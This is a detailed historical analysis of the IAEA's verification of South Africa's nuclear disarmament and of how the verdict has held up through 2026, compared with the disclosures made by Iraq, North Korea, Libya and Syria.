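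Armscor had sorted the parts by how much they revealed. It had instructions to break some down for storage as raw material and to cut up and melt others, or detonate them if they contained explosives. Kelley found the results haphazard. Workers had stored many parts without destroying them, and measuring pieces still lay around the workshops months after the programme had officially ended. But he was certain that nobody could use the weapons again. The IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister* records that South Africa later gave the agency a ploughshare made of non-nuclear material cut from one of the devices.

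South Africa treated equipment less strictly because much of it also had ordinary uses. Armscor decontaminated the machine tools that had shaped HEU and explosives and offered them for commercial work. South African officials said they had made the computerised test equipment useless by destroying its software. This is the least convincing example of destruction, because software is easy to copy and Kelley says the engineers who closed down the programme paid little or no attention to computers and codes.

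The test shafts at Vastrap were simpler. Perricos recalled that the air force, which used the range, had the wrong coordinates and could not find it at first. The IAEA and South Africa agreed to treat the shafts as useless once repairing them would be harder or more expensive than building new ones. Armscor wrote a plan that included the IAEA's suggestions and began work in June 1993. After some practical difficulties, workers finished the job between 26 and 30 July, filling the shafts with sand and casting reinforced concrete plugs at several depths.

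IAEA inspectors watched South Africa close the Vastrap test site, and members of the team visited on 11 August to confirm the result. No outsider had seen South Africa dismantle its weapons, so the inspectors had to reconstruct that work from records. Because they witnessed the closure of Vastrap directly, it is one of the best-documented parts of the disarmament.

### Burning the records

The team advised South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months, in case further questions came up, and then destroy it. According to Perricos, the inspectors followed large trucks loaded with the programme's papers out to the desert and burned everything. He did not want South Africa to keep the records it had used to prove its case, because they showed which part went where. He admitted that nobody could guarantee there were no copies.

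Kelley's rule that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis applies above all to the weapons themselves, which South Africa took apart before any inspector arrived. He writes that the team therefore had to rely on circumstantial, secondary evidence. The burning of papers in the desert was much better than the shredding of March 1993, because inspectors had studied these papers first. But they had only three months, too short a time to think of every question, and any later doubt, for instance about a part number or a missing device, would have to be settled from their own notes.

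Perricos seems to have intended that. His team took detailed notes and gave them to Blix, whose assistant was to put them in a safe in Vienna. The agency would then still have proof that the bombs were gone when South Africa no longer had its instructions for building one. The plan was reasonable, but it depended on the IAEA looking after its files, and the agency later lost most of them. A sealed archive that neither side could open alone would have been a safer way to keep the proof, but somebody would have had to guard the weapon papers in it indefinitely.

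### Suppliers and delivery systems

A prior agreement closed two subjects to inspectors, foreign suppliers and delivery systems. The exclusion of suppliers covered documents, computer codes and expertise as well as equipment and materials. According to Kelley, people on both sides largely respected these limits, though they occasionally broke them in private conversation.

South Africa separately offered its missile programme, the second exclusion, for inspection. American personnel destroyed much of the programme's capability under a bilateral agreement. No international agency existed to inspect missiles as the IAEA inspects uranium, so other countries had to take the results on trust.

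Kelley considers both exclusions reasonable and says they did not prevent the team from resolving its questions. That is largely true of the weapons the team had come to check, but each exclusion removed a possible test of South Africa's account. Suppliers' papers could have confirmed what the AEC and Armscor had bought, including imported uranium. Records of the bombs or missiles adapted to carry nuclear weapons could have shown whether the military had expected more nuclear weapons than South Africa declared. Neither set of records would have been decisive, but both would have come from outside the two organisations whose records the team was checking.

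### What South Africa had to give and what it gave

The table sets South Africa's duties from September 1991 to August 1993 beside what it offered and what it held back.

| Subject | Required | Volunteered | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | A list of all nuclear material as of 30 September 1991, open to measurement | A separate report on completeness, with past production and transfers | Names of uranium suppliers; the HEU total, which the IAEA knew but the public did not |
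| Uranium records | Accounting and operating records, kept for at least five years | Plant logs from the mid-1970s and samples of the original paper | No known logs; nobody had recorded natural and depleted uranium sent to the weapons programme |
| Places | Existing nuclear facilities and other locations holding nuclear material | Vastrap and Building 5000 in 1992; the Circle, Advena and other weapons sites in 1993; filling of the test shafts | Until March 1993, the existence of the Circle and the real purpose of Vastrap and Building 5000 |
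| Past weapons work | Probably nothing, except to clarify its reports when asked | From March 1993, the number of weapons, the programme's history, interviews, surviving parts and log books | Until March 1993, the whole programme; after that, foreign suppliers, delivery systems and the shredded papers |
| Weapon designs | Nothing | Access for a very few people | Access for everyone else, with the IAEA's agreement |

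South Africa did more than it was required to on uranium almost from the start, but did so on weapons only after de Klerk's speech. In the last column, only the restriction on designs served the inspectors' purposes as well as the government's.

### The IAEA's conclusion

The agency published its findings in September 1993. In the firmest of these, the team's audit "indicated" that all the HEU provided to the weapons programme had returned to the AEC and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. The evidence from records, facilities and surviving parts, together with the estimate of HEU production, was "consistent with the declared scope" of the programme. The team also found "no indication" that South Africa still had sensitive components that it had neither made useless nor converted to commercial non-nuclear or peaceful nuclear use.

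The IAEA did not say that South Africa's history of the programme was complete, although judging this had been one of the team's objectives. It also did not separately judge the dates. When he accepted the ploughshare, the IAEA's Director General called the wording "carefully drafted" and said it reflected that categorical statements were impossible in this area. Von Baeckmann and colleagues likewise wrote in 1995 that some uncertainty remained, as it always does when a large nuclear programme comes under safeguards.

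Others have described the result more strongly than the IAEA did in its report. Stumpf called it a "positive verdict" on the completeness of the dismantling, and Kelley writes that by every indication the agency was satisfied that South Africa had made a complete declaration. They may well be right about what the inspectors believed.

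## How far the verdict has held, 1994 to 2026

No evidence of a hidden South African bomb or an undeclared store of HEU has become public since the IAEA reported its findings in September 1993, despite plenty of chances for it to appear. The ANC took power in May 1994 and had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets, hundreds of former employees knew parts of the story, and inspectors kept returning for almost twenty years. But the IAEA has since lost much of the evidence behind its verdict, and South Africa still has not published its uranium figures.

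### What South Africa gained

Other governments soon admitted South Africa to the bodies that run the non-proliferation system. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004) dates its membership of the Zangger Committee to 1993 and of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1995. In both groups, exporting countries agree on conditions for selling nuclear goods. South Africa, which had broken sanctions to equip its weapons programme, now helped to set those conditions. It also returned to the IAEA's board, where it had lost its seat to Egypt in 1977. In *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*, Minty says his government chose him to serve there in 1995.

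The NPT's original term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members met to decide whether to extend it. South Africa backed an indefinite extension, although many other non-aligned countries wanted to keep more pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. It also proposed a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process, which the conference adopted. South Africa could make this case to both camps because it had given up its own weapons.

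In April 1996, African states signed the Treaty of Pelindaba, which made the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its name comes from the site where the AEC had stored the HEU from the bombs. South Africa ratified it in 1998 according to Kelley, though Cirincione dates its membership to 1997. Article 6 obliges any member that has made nuclear explosives to declare the capability, destroy the devices and let the IAEA verify the destruction. South Africa had volunteered most of this in 1993, but it had dismantled its weapons before inspectors could watch.

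It is hard to say how much of this welcome was a reward for the disclosure. The first democratic election came only thirteen months after de Klerk's speech, and most governments would have welcomed Nelson Mandela's South Africa anyway. But exporting countries would have found it awkward to admit a state they still suspected of hiding bomb material, so the disclosure probably removed an obstacle. Praise for the disarmament continued well beyond those years. *South African nuclear policy praised by international nuclear agency chief* (Campbell, 2009) reports that in July 2009 the IAEA's outgoing head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said South Africa had made "the right choice".

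South Africa also kept its HEU, hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable metal. In Kelley's comparison of three disarmament cases, the IAEA removed tonnes of nuclear material from Iraq, and the United States took even a single storage cylinder of uranium from Libya. Kelley attributes the difference to trust, but points out that the IAEA does not grant trust. Libya gave up its material because other governments pressured it to. South Africa needed no special permission to keep HEU under safeguards, so its reward was that nobody forced it to give the uranium up.

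### The long wait for full assurance

The IAEA finished checking the correctness of the initial report by 1995, but it monitored the old weapons equipment for another nine years. Inspectors had agreed to let other factories have the equipment, although they had destroyed such equipment in Iraq. Perricos recalled in the PNNL interviews that inspectors then had to visit these factories to verify that the equipment from the Circle was still being used for peaceful work.

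South Africa's Additional Protocol took effect in 2002 and gave inspectors a legal right to some of the access they had been given by invitation. In 2004 the IAEA sent a special mission back to the main sites, including Pelindaba, the Circle, Advena and the Somchem ammunition works. Kelley says it also went to plants that could have supported the programme but had never taken part. The inspectors examined equipment again, interviewed staff and found no visible nuclear activity at the plants capable of weapons work. The agency then ended its special oversight, which the safeguards agreement had never required and which took up inspectors' time.

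The IAEA's highest level of assurance, the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, came later still. The agency draws this conclusion when it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It repeats the assessment every year.

Kelley cites the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2010, published in 2011, as the first to include South Africa. Minty confirmed the year in November 2011, when he told the IAEA's board that the conclusion had appeared in the agency's implementation report for 2010, along with first-time conclusions for four other states (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*, 2011). The Belfer Center also gives 2010, but it cites the statement for 2011 and a total of 58 states, so that total is probably for 2011.

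Minty said it had taken the IAEA "nearly 18 years" to reach this point. He was asking the board to be patient with Iran, so he had a reason to stress the length. The figure is correct if one counts from 1993, but it exaggerates how long inspectors had doubts about South Africa. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol. The model protocol dates from 1997, and South Africa's took effect in 2002, so verification can explain about eight years of the wait.

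States with no history of nuclear weapons can also wait a long time for the IAEA's broader conclusion. The IAEA reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, and that it drew the conclusion for only 75 of them. Morocco, which has never had nuclear weapons, received it for the first time that year.

The IAEA reached its verdict before it had measured everything. According to Kelley, inspectors were still working on the drums of waste at Pelindaba until 2012. He calls this an accounting problem and says nobody feared that the weapons programme would return. Albright (2015) reports in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that the work led to revised figures that added a relatively small amount to the declared HEU.

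The initial report of 1991 had therefore slightly understated South Africa's HEU. This barely weakens the verdict, because the extra uranium was in drums that the AEC had shown to inspectors. It may also explain part of the U-235 that seemed to be missing from the pilot enrichment plant. But neither the IAEA nor South Africa has published the amount in the drums or the size of the remaining gap, so outsiders cannot check whether the uranium in the drums accounts for the gap.

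### From correctness to completeness

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked declarations for correctness. In the PNNL interviews, former staff recall that Iraq, North Korea and South Africa changed this within about two years. Perricos said they decided that "correctness is not good enough". A colleague remembered a long discussion in Hans Blix's offices about whether a correct declaration was by definition complete. They settled on two terms, and completeness covered undeclared activities as well as material.

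Perricos remembered North Korea as the first country where the agency had investigated whether a state's declaration was complete, and South Africa as the second. The dates suggest that the work overlapped, since the South African team started in December 1991 and North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Whichever came first, South Africa was the encouraging case, because it showed that inspectors could test a declaration for completeness if the state helped them. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors who were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea refused access when inspectors found discrepancies in its figures.

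That help was hard to turn into a rule. Perricos called it lucky that the AEC had kept fifteen years of operating records, and the IAEA could hardly rely on other countries having done the same. The Additional Protocol instead requires states to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, which South Africa's 1991 agreement had left out. It also gives inspectors access to more places, including decommissioned facilities, to confirm that they are out of use. Under these terms, a state would find it much harder to leave a former workshop like the Circle off its declaration.

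Minty notes that South Africa took part in a voluntary scheme, which the IAEA's board approved in 1993, for reporting exports and imports of certain nuclear equipment. The protocol later required similar reports.

The Additional Protocol is optional, and it still does not require a state that signs it to hand over decades-old plant logs or write a history of its weapons work. This evidence did most to convince the inspectors in 1993, and a government in de Klerk's position today would still have to volunteer it.

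### The lost inspection files

After South Africa's weapons papers were burned, the proof was in the IAEA's own notes. Blix had told the team to hand in all its records and not to share them with member states. The agency resented outsiders' control over its work in Iraq and wanted to run the South African mission alone. Some embassies in Vienna treated their nationals on the team to good dinners to try to learn the findings, but Kelley says the records went to the team leader, who kept them locked up.

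The IAEA then lost the detailed records and photographs, apparently in the late 1990s, as offices moved and people retired. Staff who looked for them in 2004 found virtually none. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them in 2009. Perricos told the PNNL interviewers that his own notes seemed to have passed from one Director General to the next and that he had no idea what had happened to them.

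The agency had given no copies to anyone else, so its loss was total. The published reports contain the conclusions but little of the evidence. Kelley complains that the reports served the political aim of showing that the programme had ended properly, but would not help anyone repeat the work.

The loss of these records weakens the findings on the weapons more than those on the uranium. Nobody can repeat the matching of log books with numbered parts, because the log books were burned and the notes are gone. Much of the detail survives only in Kelley's memory and papers, which others cannot fully check. The uranium accounts are easier to check because much of the material still exists, though a good part of the weapons HEU has since become reactor fuel.

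Former South African staff could fill some of the gaps, although secrecy rules still limit what they may say. Some have published anyway. *Armament and Disarmament* (2003), which Kelley cites, is by three men who had worked for Armscor, the AEC and the air force.

Researchers in South Africa have also tried to collect what people remember while they still can. In June 2021 the University of the Witwatersrand and VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, held an online workshop on whether the country's disarmament had provided "sufficient assurance". The speakers included a consultant on the enrichment process and Neville Whiting, a former director in the IAEA's safeguards department. VERTIC (2021) calls South Africa's case the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme had made outside international safeguards, which is a strong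 reason to regret the missing files.

The 2021 meeting was part of an effort to set up an African centre for disarmament verification. By April 2026 such a centre existed, and it helped the University of the Western Cape and VERTIC run a two-day workshop in Cape Town on building expertise in countries without nuclear weapons. According to Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026), its director told the workshop that many of the technical tools for verifying warheads already exist, but that combining them in a system governments will accept is harder. He also said that verification can take decades to reach high confidence. South Africa's experience supports his point about time, even though the country had only six bombs and a willing government.

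### The uranium South Africa still has

Cirincione warned in 2004 that questions about South Africa's nuclear complex would remain until the country published its exact uranium figures, which it still has not done. Albright, the head of the Institute for Science and International Security, has made the most detailed public estimate of what happened to the highly enriched uranium.

| HEU, according to Albright | Amount (kg) | Average enrichment |
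|---|---|---|
| Made by the pilot enrichment plant | about 990 | 68% |
| Supplied to the weapons programme | about 478 | 87.4% |
| Assigned to the SAFARI-1 reactor by September 1991 | about 215 | 46% |
| Blended into low-enriched fuel | almost 170 | 92 kg at 90%, the rest at about 28% |
| In stock when South Africa joined the NPT | over 800 | about 70% |
| In stock at the end of 2014, mostly irradiated | 700–750 | not given |

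These figures agree fairly well with Cochran's from twenty years earlier. Albright's 990 kilograms would contain about 670 kilograms of U-235, and Cochran's 735 kilograms of 90 per cent material, together with the fuel made for SAFARI-1, would contain about 700. The two men counted in different ways and may have shared some sources, so the agreement only moderately supports either estimate. Albright also confirms Cochran's guess that much of the HEU was less enriched than South Africa wanted for its bombs.

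The IAEA found that all the weapons HEU had returned to the AEC, but Albright estimates that the weapons programme lost about 6 kilograms. He does not suggest that anyone took it, and a factory that melts and machines metal will lose some. So "all" in the IAEA's report must mean all except normal processing losses.

After joining the treaty, South Africa used the HEU in its SAFARI-1 reactor. From 1994 the reactor ran on fuel enriched to 90 per cent, and Albright calculates that it had used about 225 kilograms of this material by the time it switched to low-enriched fuel in 2009. The reactor also irradiated HEU enriched to 45 per cent to make molybdenum-99, the source of the most widely used isotope in medical scans, and South Africa became one of the world's leading suppliers. In the early 2000s its officials argued for converting the reactor to low-enriched fuel, partly to save HEU for this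 profitable business.

The United States wanted most of the HEU out of the country. In August 2011 it took back the last of the spent fuel it had supplied, and it expected 770 more spent fuel elements in 2012 and 2013, probably most of those South Africa had made from its own HEU. They had not arrived by late 2014. Albright thought South Africa then still had 220 to 250 kilograms of unused HEU enriched to 80 or 90 per cent, enough for four bombs of the old type at 55 kilograms each.

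The government confirms that South Africa still has the HEU but says little else about it. In an undated official reply published by People's Assembly, it said that Necsa, the AEC's successor, still stored the material and had neither diluted it nor sent it to America. The IAEA monitors it remotely around the clock and makes planned and unplanned visits. The minister responsible, Gwede Mantashe, said the enrichment level was classified, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

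IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that non-nuclear-weapon states together had about 4 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025. According to the update, the IAEA safeguards all of this HEU. The update gives no separate figure for South Africa, but if Albright's estimate for 2014 is still roughly right, the country has 5 to 8 per cent of the total.

The case for keeping the figures secret has weakened since the AEC first made it in 1993. Some countries now regularly declare their civilian HEU through the IAEA, but South Africa does not. A thief would learn little from an official total beyond what Albright has already published. Publishing the total would let outsiders compare it with their own estimates, though it would not prove that the 1991 declaration was complete.

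Uranium accounts also cannot show where the programme's skills went. Cirincione mentions reports that South African scientists were working in the Middle East and that the AEC had secretly sold equipment to China. In 1993, Kelley saw the Circle making magnets of a size and strength suited to uranium centrifuges. He thinks this work may have helped the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied Libya and Iran, but he does not document a delivery. South Africa's declaration about its own bombs could be entirely true even if its engineers were helping others to build one.

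### The chemical and biological programmes

South Africa was much less open about its other secret weapons. In the 1980s its military started a chemical and biological weapons programme called Project Coast. South Africa had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, so its biological weapons work, unlike its nuclear weapons, broke a treaty it had already joined. It ended the chemical work before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995.

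No international body verified that South Africa had ended this work or destroyed what it had made. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate began work only in 1997. Much of what the public knows comes from South Africa's own Truth and Reconciliation Commission and its trial of Wouter Basson, the military doctor who ran the project.

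Because the same government was responsible for both programmes, this contrast makes it hard to explain the nuclear disclosure by a general policy of openness. Nuclear inspectors were already in the country and asking about hundreds of kilograms of HEU. Biological weapons faced no comparable inspections, and a material balance would not reveal a stockpile because a laboratory can grow a large one from a tiny sample. De Klerk could also admit to the bombs without admitting that South Africa had broken a treaty, which he could not have done with biological weapons.

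### The American allegation of 2025

The United States raised a new suspicion on 7 February 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order cutting off aid to South Africa. One of the order's stated reasons was that South Africa was reviving relations with Iran to develop "commercial, military, and nuclear arrangements", but it gave no details. South Africa denied the charge and said it had no nuclear cooperation with Iran.

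The order did not accuse South Africa of making weapons or hiding uranium, so it did not challenge the verdict of 1993. That verdict also cannot show whether the order's charge is true. The IAEA's annual conclusion covers nuclear material and activities in South Africa, and a private understanding with another government might leave no trace in either. South Africa's earlier conduct gives the charge little support. In 2011 Minty called on Iran to carry out the Security Council's demands, including suspending enrichment, though he also warned the board against rushing to conclusions. If South Africa had exported nuclear equipment to Iran, its Additional Protocol would have obliged it to report the sale. The IAEA could have looked into a specific claim, but without one its inspectors had nothing to check.

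## What other states disclosed, 1991 to 2026

Since 1991 the IAEA has also investigated secret nuclear work in Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria. So far as anyone knows, none of these countries had a finished weapon when inspectors began, although North Korea built some later. All four were already members of the NPT when they did most of this work. South Africa could argue that its bombs had broken no agreement, but these governments had hidden material or facilities they should have declared. Much of what they eventually disclosed was therefore information they were already required to report.

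### Iraq after the Gulf War

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long. According to Kelley, who later became a deputy leader of the IAEA's team there, it described only what the agency had been inspecting before the war. Within weeks inspectors found undeclared facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. One facility was a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim that secretly produced uranium concentrate. The IAEA had not known about the plant, but the United States had, and bombed it on the third night of the war.

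For several years Iraq mostly admitted only what inspectors had already found. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn and seized thousands of pages. Iraqi officials took back the papers from the first building and held the team in a car park for days over those from the second. The team left with two progress reports on the weapons programme, which guided inspectors' work for years. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, the programme's military head and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan, and Iraqi officials then handed over many documents they had been withholding. Inspectors did not force this handover, but Kamel could now reveal the same secrets, much as an ANC government could have revealed South Africa's.

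By then Iraq had damaged its own case by secretly destroying much of its chemical and biological weaponry and many of its banned missiles in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and few usable records. When it later said that these weapons no longer existed, it could not prove it. In South Africa inspectors could still weigh the HEU, but nerve agent poured into a pit leaves much less to measure. Kelley says inspectors in Iraq also lost some evidence because they feared their mission would end early and destroyed centrifuge parts before studying them properly.

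Iraq cooperated extensively in early 2003, when an American-led invasion was close. Inspectors searched the offices of Iraqi trading companies and found papers that contradicted Western claims of a revived nuclear programme. Over the years, they had also followed up rumours of hidden nuclear sites. French military divers had searched the Tigris for the water intake of a reactor supposedly hidden under a housing complex, and an American dam engineer had checked whether a dam near Mosul was cover for nuclear construction. Neither found anything. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA's head told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

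The IAEA largely believed Iraq about nuclear weapons, while the American and British governments did not. Even the inspectors had open questions about chemical and biological weapons, mostly because Iraq had destroyed weapons without documenting it. American investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had lied for twelve years, so other governments had good reason to doubt it, but Kelley's account suggests that better nuclear evidence would not have stopped the war.

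Iraq could not be voluntarily transparent because the Security Council had already demanded full disclosure. Even complete openness in 2003 would have counted only as late compliance.

### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium, the other main bomb material. In its initial report, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990. When Hans Blix visited in May 1992, officials invited the IAEA to see any site it wished, including sites not on their list. This offer was, on paper, as generous as South Africa's standing invitation.

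Inspectors could test the claim about 1990 because one isotope of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Chemically separating plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. Samples from the plant indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste did not match the declared product. North Korea must have separated more plutonium than it had declared, though the measurements could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

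This contradiction was more serious than the U-235 missing from South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. Poor measurement of the tails could explain the missing U-235, but not plutonium of three different ages.

The IAEA suspected that two sites at Yongbyon held waste from the undeclared work. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear purpose and would not let inspectors examine them properly. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March, twelve days before de Klerk's speech, it announced that it would leave the NPT.

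North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors take the samples they needed, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. Later that year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In the PNNL interviews, Perricos recalled monitoring it without North Korean help, in unheated buildings at 30 degrees below zero. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

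*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of the IAEA's work in Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Libya, notes that inspectors never finished verifying North Korea's 1992 declaration. It also points out that refusing access can strengthen a state's position, because other governments are reluctant to abandon talks that might still stop a weapons programme. North Korea's refusal ruined its credibility but gave it bargaining power.

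### Libya's surrender

Libya had bought enrichment equipment and uranium from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network but was far from being able to build a bomb. It approached Britain in March 2003, around the time the invasion of Iraq began. After months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced in December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

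Kelley thinks Libya surrendered a failing programme because of what it saw happen to Iraq. That probably mattered, but Libya had also wanted relief from sanctions for years, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, then knew that they had found his supply line, and, like de Klerk, he could not count on keeping the programme secret.

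Libya already had to declare its nuclear material and facilities under a safeguards agreement it had been breaking. It went further by handing over drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, which Kelley says came from Pakistan. Western intelligence agencies had followed Libya's dealings with Khan closely, yet the drawings surprised all of them. Libya could probably have burned the papers without anyone noticing, so giving them up is good evidence that it was not just confessing to what others already knew.

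Two inspectors with security clearances from nuclear-weapon states studied Libya's nuclear weapon drawings and then searched the country for the means to build the weapon. Meanwhile, the United States removed the drawings, the centrifuges and the uranium gas. With the equipment gone, other governments had to rely much less on Libya's future intentions than on South Africa's.

In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council only for information. Giving up the nuclear weapons programme looked like a much worse bargain for Gaddafi in 2011, when rebels overthrew him with the help of NATO aircraft. North Korea has since pointed to his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

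### Syria's new government

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it had been a secret nuclear reactor. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied this and cleared the site. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, satellite images showed that Syria landscaped three more locations and removed large containers soon after the IAEA asked to visit them. IAEA (2011) records Syria's legal argument, which resembled North Korea's, that it had no obligation to provide more information because all four sites were military and non-nuclear. In June 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

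Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three other locations in 2024, and they found particles of processed natural uranium at one of them (Arms Control Association, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to give the IAEA unrestricted access (Davenport, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026). Syria made its most important disclosure on 17 July 2026, when it wrote to the agency about an undeclared nuclear site and invited it to inspect what was there.

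Inspectors visited in August. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The Institute for Science and International Security had estimated years earlier that Syria might have about 50 tonnes of uranium metal for the reactor, so the rods may well be a complete load of fuel.

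Physical evidence at Deir ez-Zor also survived Assad's attempt to remove it. Excavation uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA called consistent with a reactor, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). One of the three related locations had been for making uranium compounds or fuel. Another had stored construction materials and was connected with plans for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

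The letter of July 2026 was less spontaneous than it looked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes months of secret diplomacy over a storage site called "Site 99". Israel had bombed its entrances soon after Assad's fall and, according to Israeli officials, threatened to bomb it again if the nuclear material stayed there or Syria tried to reach it. When the Americans raised the subject, Syrian officials said they had not known the material was there. Israel later suspected from movements nearby that Syria was trying to retrieve it. The United States asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA.

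This account comes largely from unnamed American and Israeli officials, and the Americans wanted credit for the outcome. But the timing fits, since they put the agreement with the IAEA within days of Syria's letter. If they are right, Syria told the IAEA a great deal and Washington very little. Syria also had its own motive. Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute, quoted by Axios, said the new government was eager to settle inherited nuclear and chemical weapons issues that could hurt its international standing. The government has also been cooperating on chemical weapons, whereas South Africa never opened Project Coast to international inspectors in the same way.

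Little of what the letter disclosed was legally voluntary. The IAEA concluded that Syria should have declared the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store. The new government supplied the missing accounting reports and design information, as it was required to. Because Syria has no Additional Protocol, the government probably exceeded its obligations when it gave unrestricted access and helped with the excavation.

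Other governments accepted the result quickly. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* that on 9 September 2026 the board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach and commended it for its "transparency and cooperation". Syria kept the uranium, although American officials had expected the IAEA to remove it. Grossi said the choice was Syria's. Natural uranium metal cannot fuel a bomb without much further work, so the board took a smaller risk than it had with South Africa's HEU.

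The board's decision covers less than the verdict on South Africa. The IAEA said it had resolved the questions it had previously put to the board, which is a narrower claim than saying Syria's declarations are now complete. In *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026), ISIS objects that the new findings do not reveal the full scope of the project or of North Korea's help with it. Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the board, welcomed the resolution but asked where the material had come from. Without knowing how much uranium Syria acquired, inspectors cannot check the completeness of its declarations with the kind of balance they used for South Africa's enrichment plant.

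Britain also wants Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force. The European Union asked Syria to do so "without delay" in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Until the protocol is in force, the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion for Syria that it eventually drew for South Africa.

### The five cases together

| State | What it had to reveal | What it offered beyond that | What prompted it | Who believed it |
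|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991–93 | Nuclear material and existing facilities, but probably not past weapons work | Old plant logs; from March 1993, access to weapons sites, parts and staff | A new president's policy; then suspicion about the HEU and the approach of majority rule | The IAEA and, in time, most governments |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Everything about its banned weapons | Nothing, because the Security Council had demanded everything | Defeat, a defection and finally the threat of invasion | The IAEA on nuclear weapons by 2003, but not the American or British government |
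| North Korea, 1992–93 | All nuclear material and facilities | An invitation to any site, which failed at the two that mattered | Its new safeguards agreement | Neither the IAEA nor its board |
| Libya, 2003–04 | All nuclear material and facilities | Weapon drawings and the removal of its equipment | Talks with Britain and the United States, sanctions, a seized shipment and the war in Iraq | The IAEA, Britain and the United States |
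| Syria, 2025–26 | The uranium, reactor, fuel plant and fuel store | Unrestricted access and help with excavation | A new government, and American and Israeli pressure | The IAEA's board, though some governments still have questions |

*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* concludes that a state's desire to show it was complying mattered most in the four cases it studied, and that inspectors' technical ability never decided the outcome. This explains why inspectors finished fairly quickly in South Africa and Libya, but not what happened in Iraq in 2003, where inspectors got the cooperation they needed and the governments planning the war still did not believe the result.

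A change of aims was easier to believe under a new leader. De Klerk could close his predecessors' programme, and al-Sharaa could blame Assad for Syria's. Gaddafi stayed in power, but he let the Americans take his equipment away, which was hard to fake. Saddam Hussein no longer had a nuclear programme by 2003, but he had hidden the earlier one himself and had no comparable way to show that his aims had changed.

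South Africa had the best surviving records. Inspectors in Libya could compare its account with what Western intelligence agencies knew about Khan's sales, and in Syria they had the metal and the remains of the reactor. Iraq had destroyed weapons without keeping proof. In North Korea the physical evidence contradicted the government's declaration, so more evidence would probably have made matters worse for the government.

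South Africa was also the only one of the five with no clear violation to punish, at least for building the bombs. That must have made confession easier, but Libya and Syria show that a state can confess even when there is a clear violation. The board formally recorded Libya's violation while praising its cooperation, and in Syria the government responsible had already fallen.

The friendliness of outside powers matches the outcomes most closely. The United States and Britain wanted Libya's disarmament to succeed, and the United States restrained Israel over Syria. In 2003, however, the United States and Britain were preparing to invade Iraq. South Africa fits less well because the CIA doubted its declaration, but by 1993 most governments wanted its political transition to work. Friendliness may also be partly a result of disclosure, because governments warm to a state that opens its sites.

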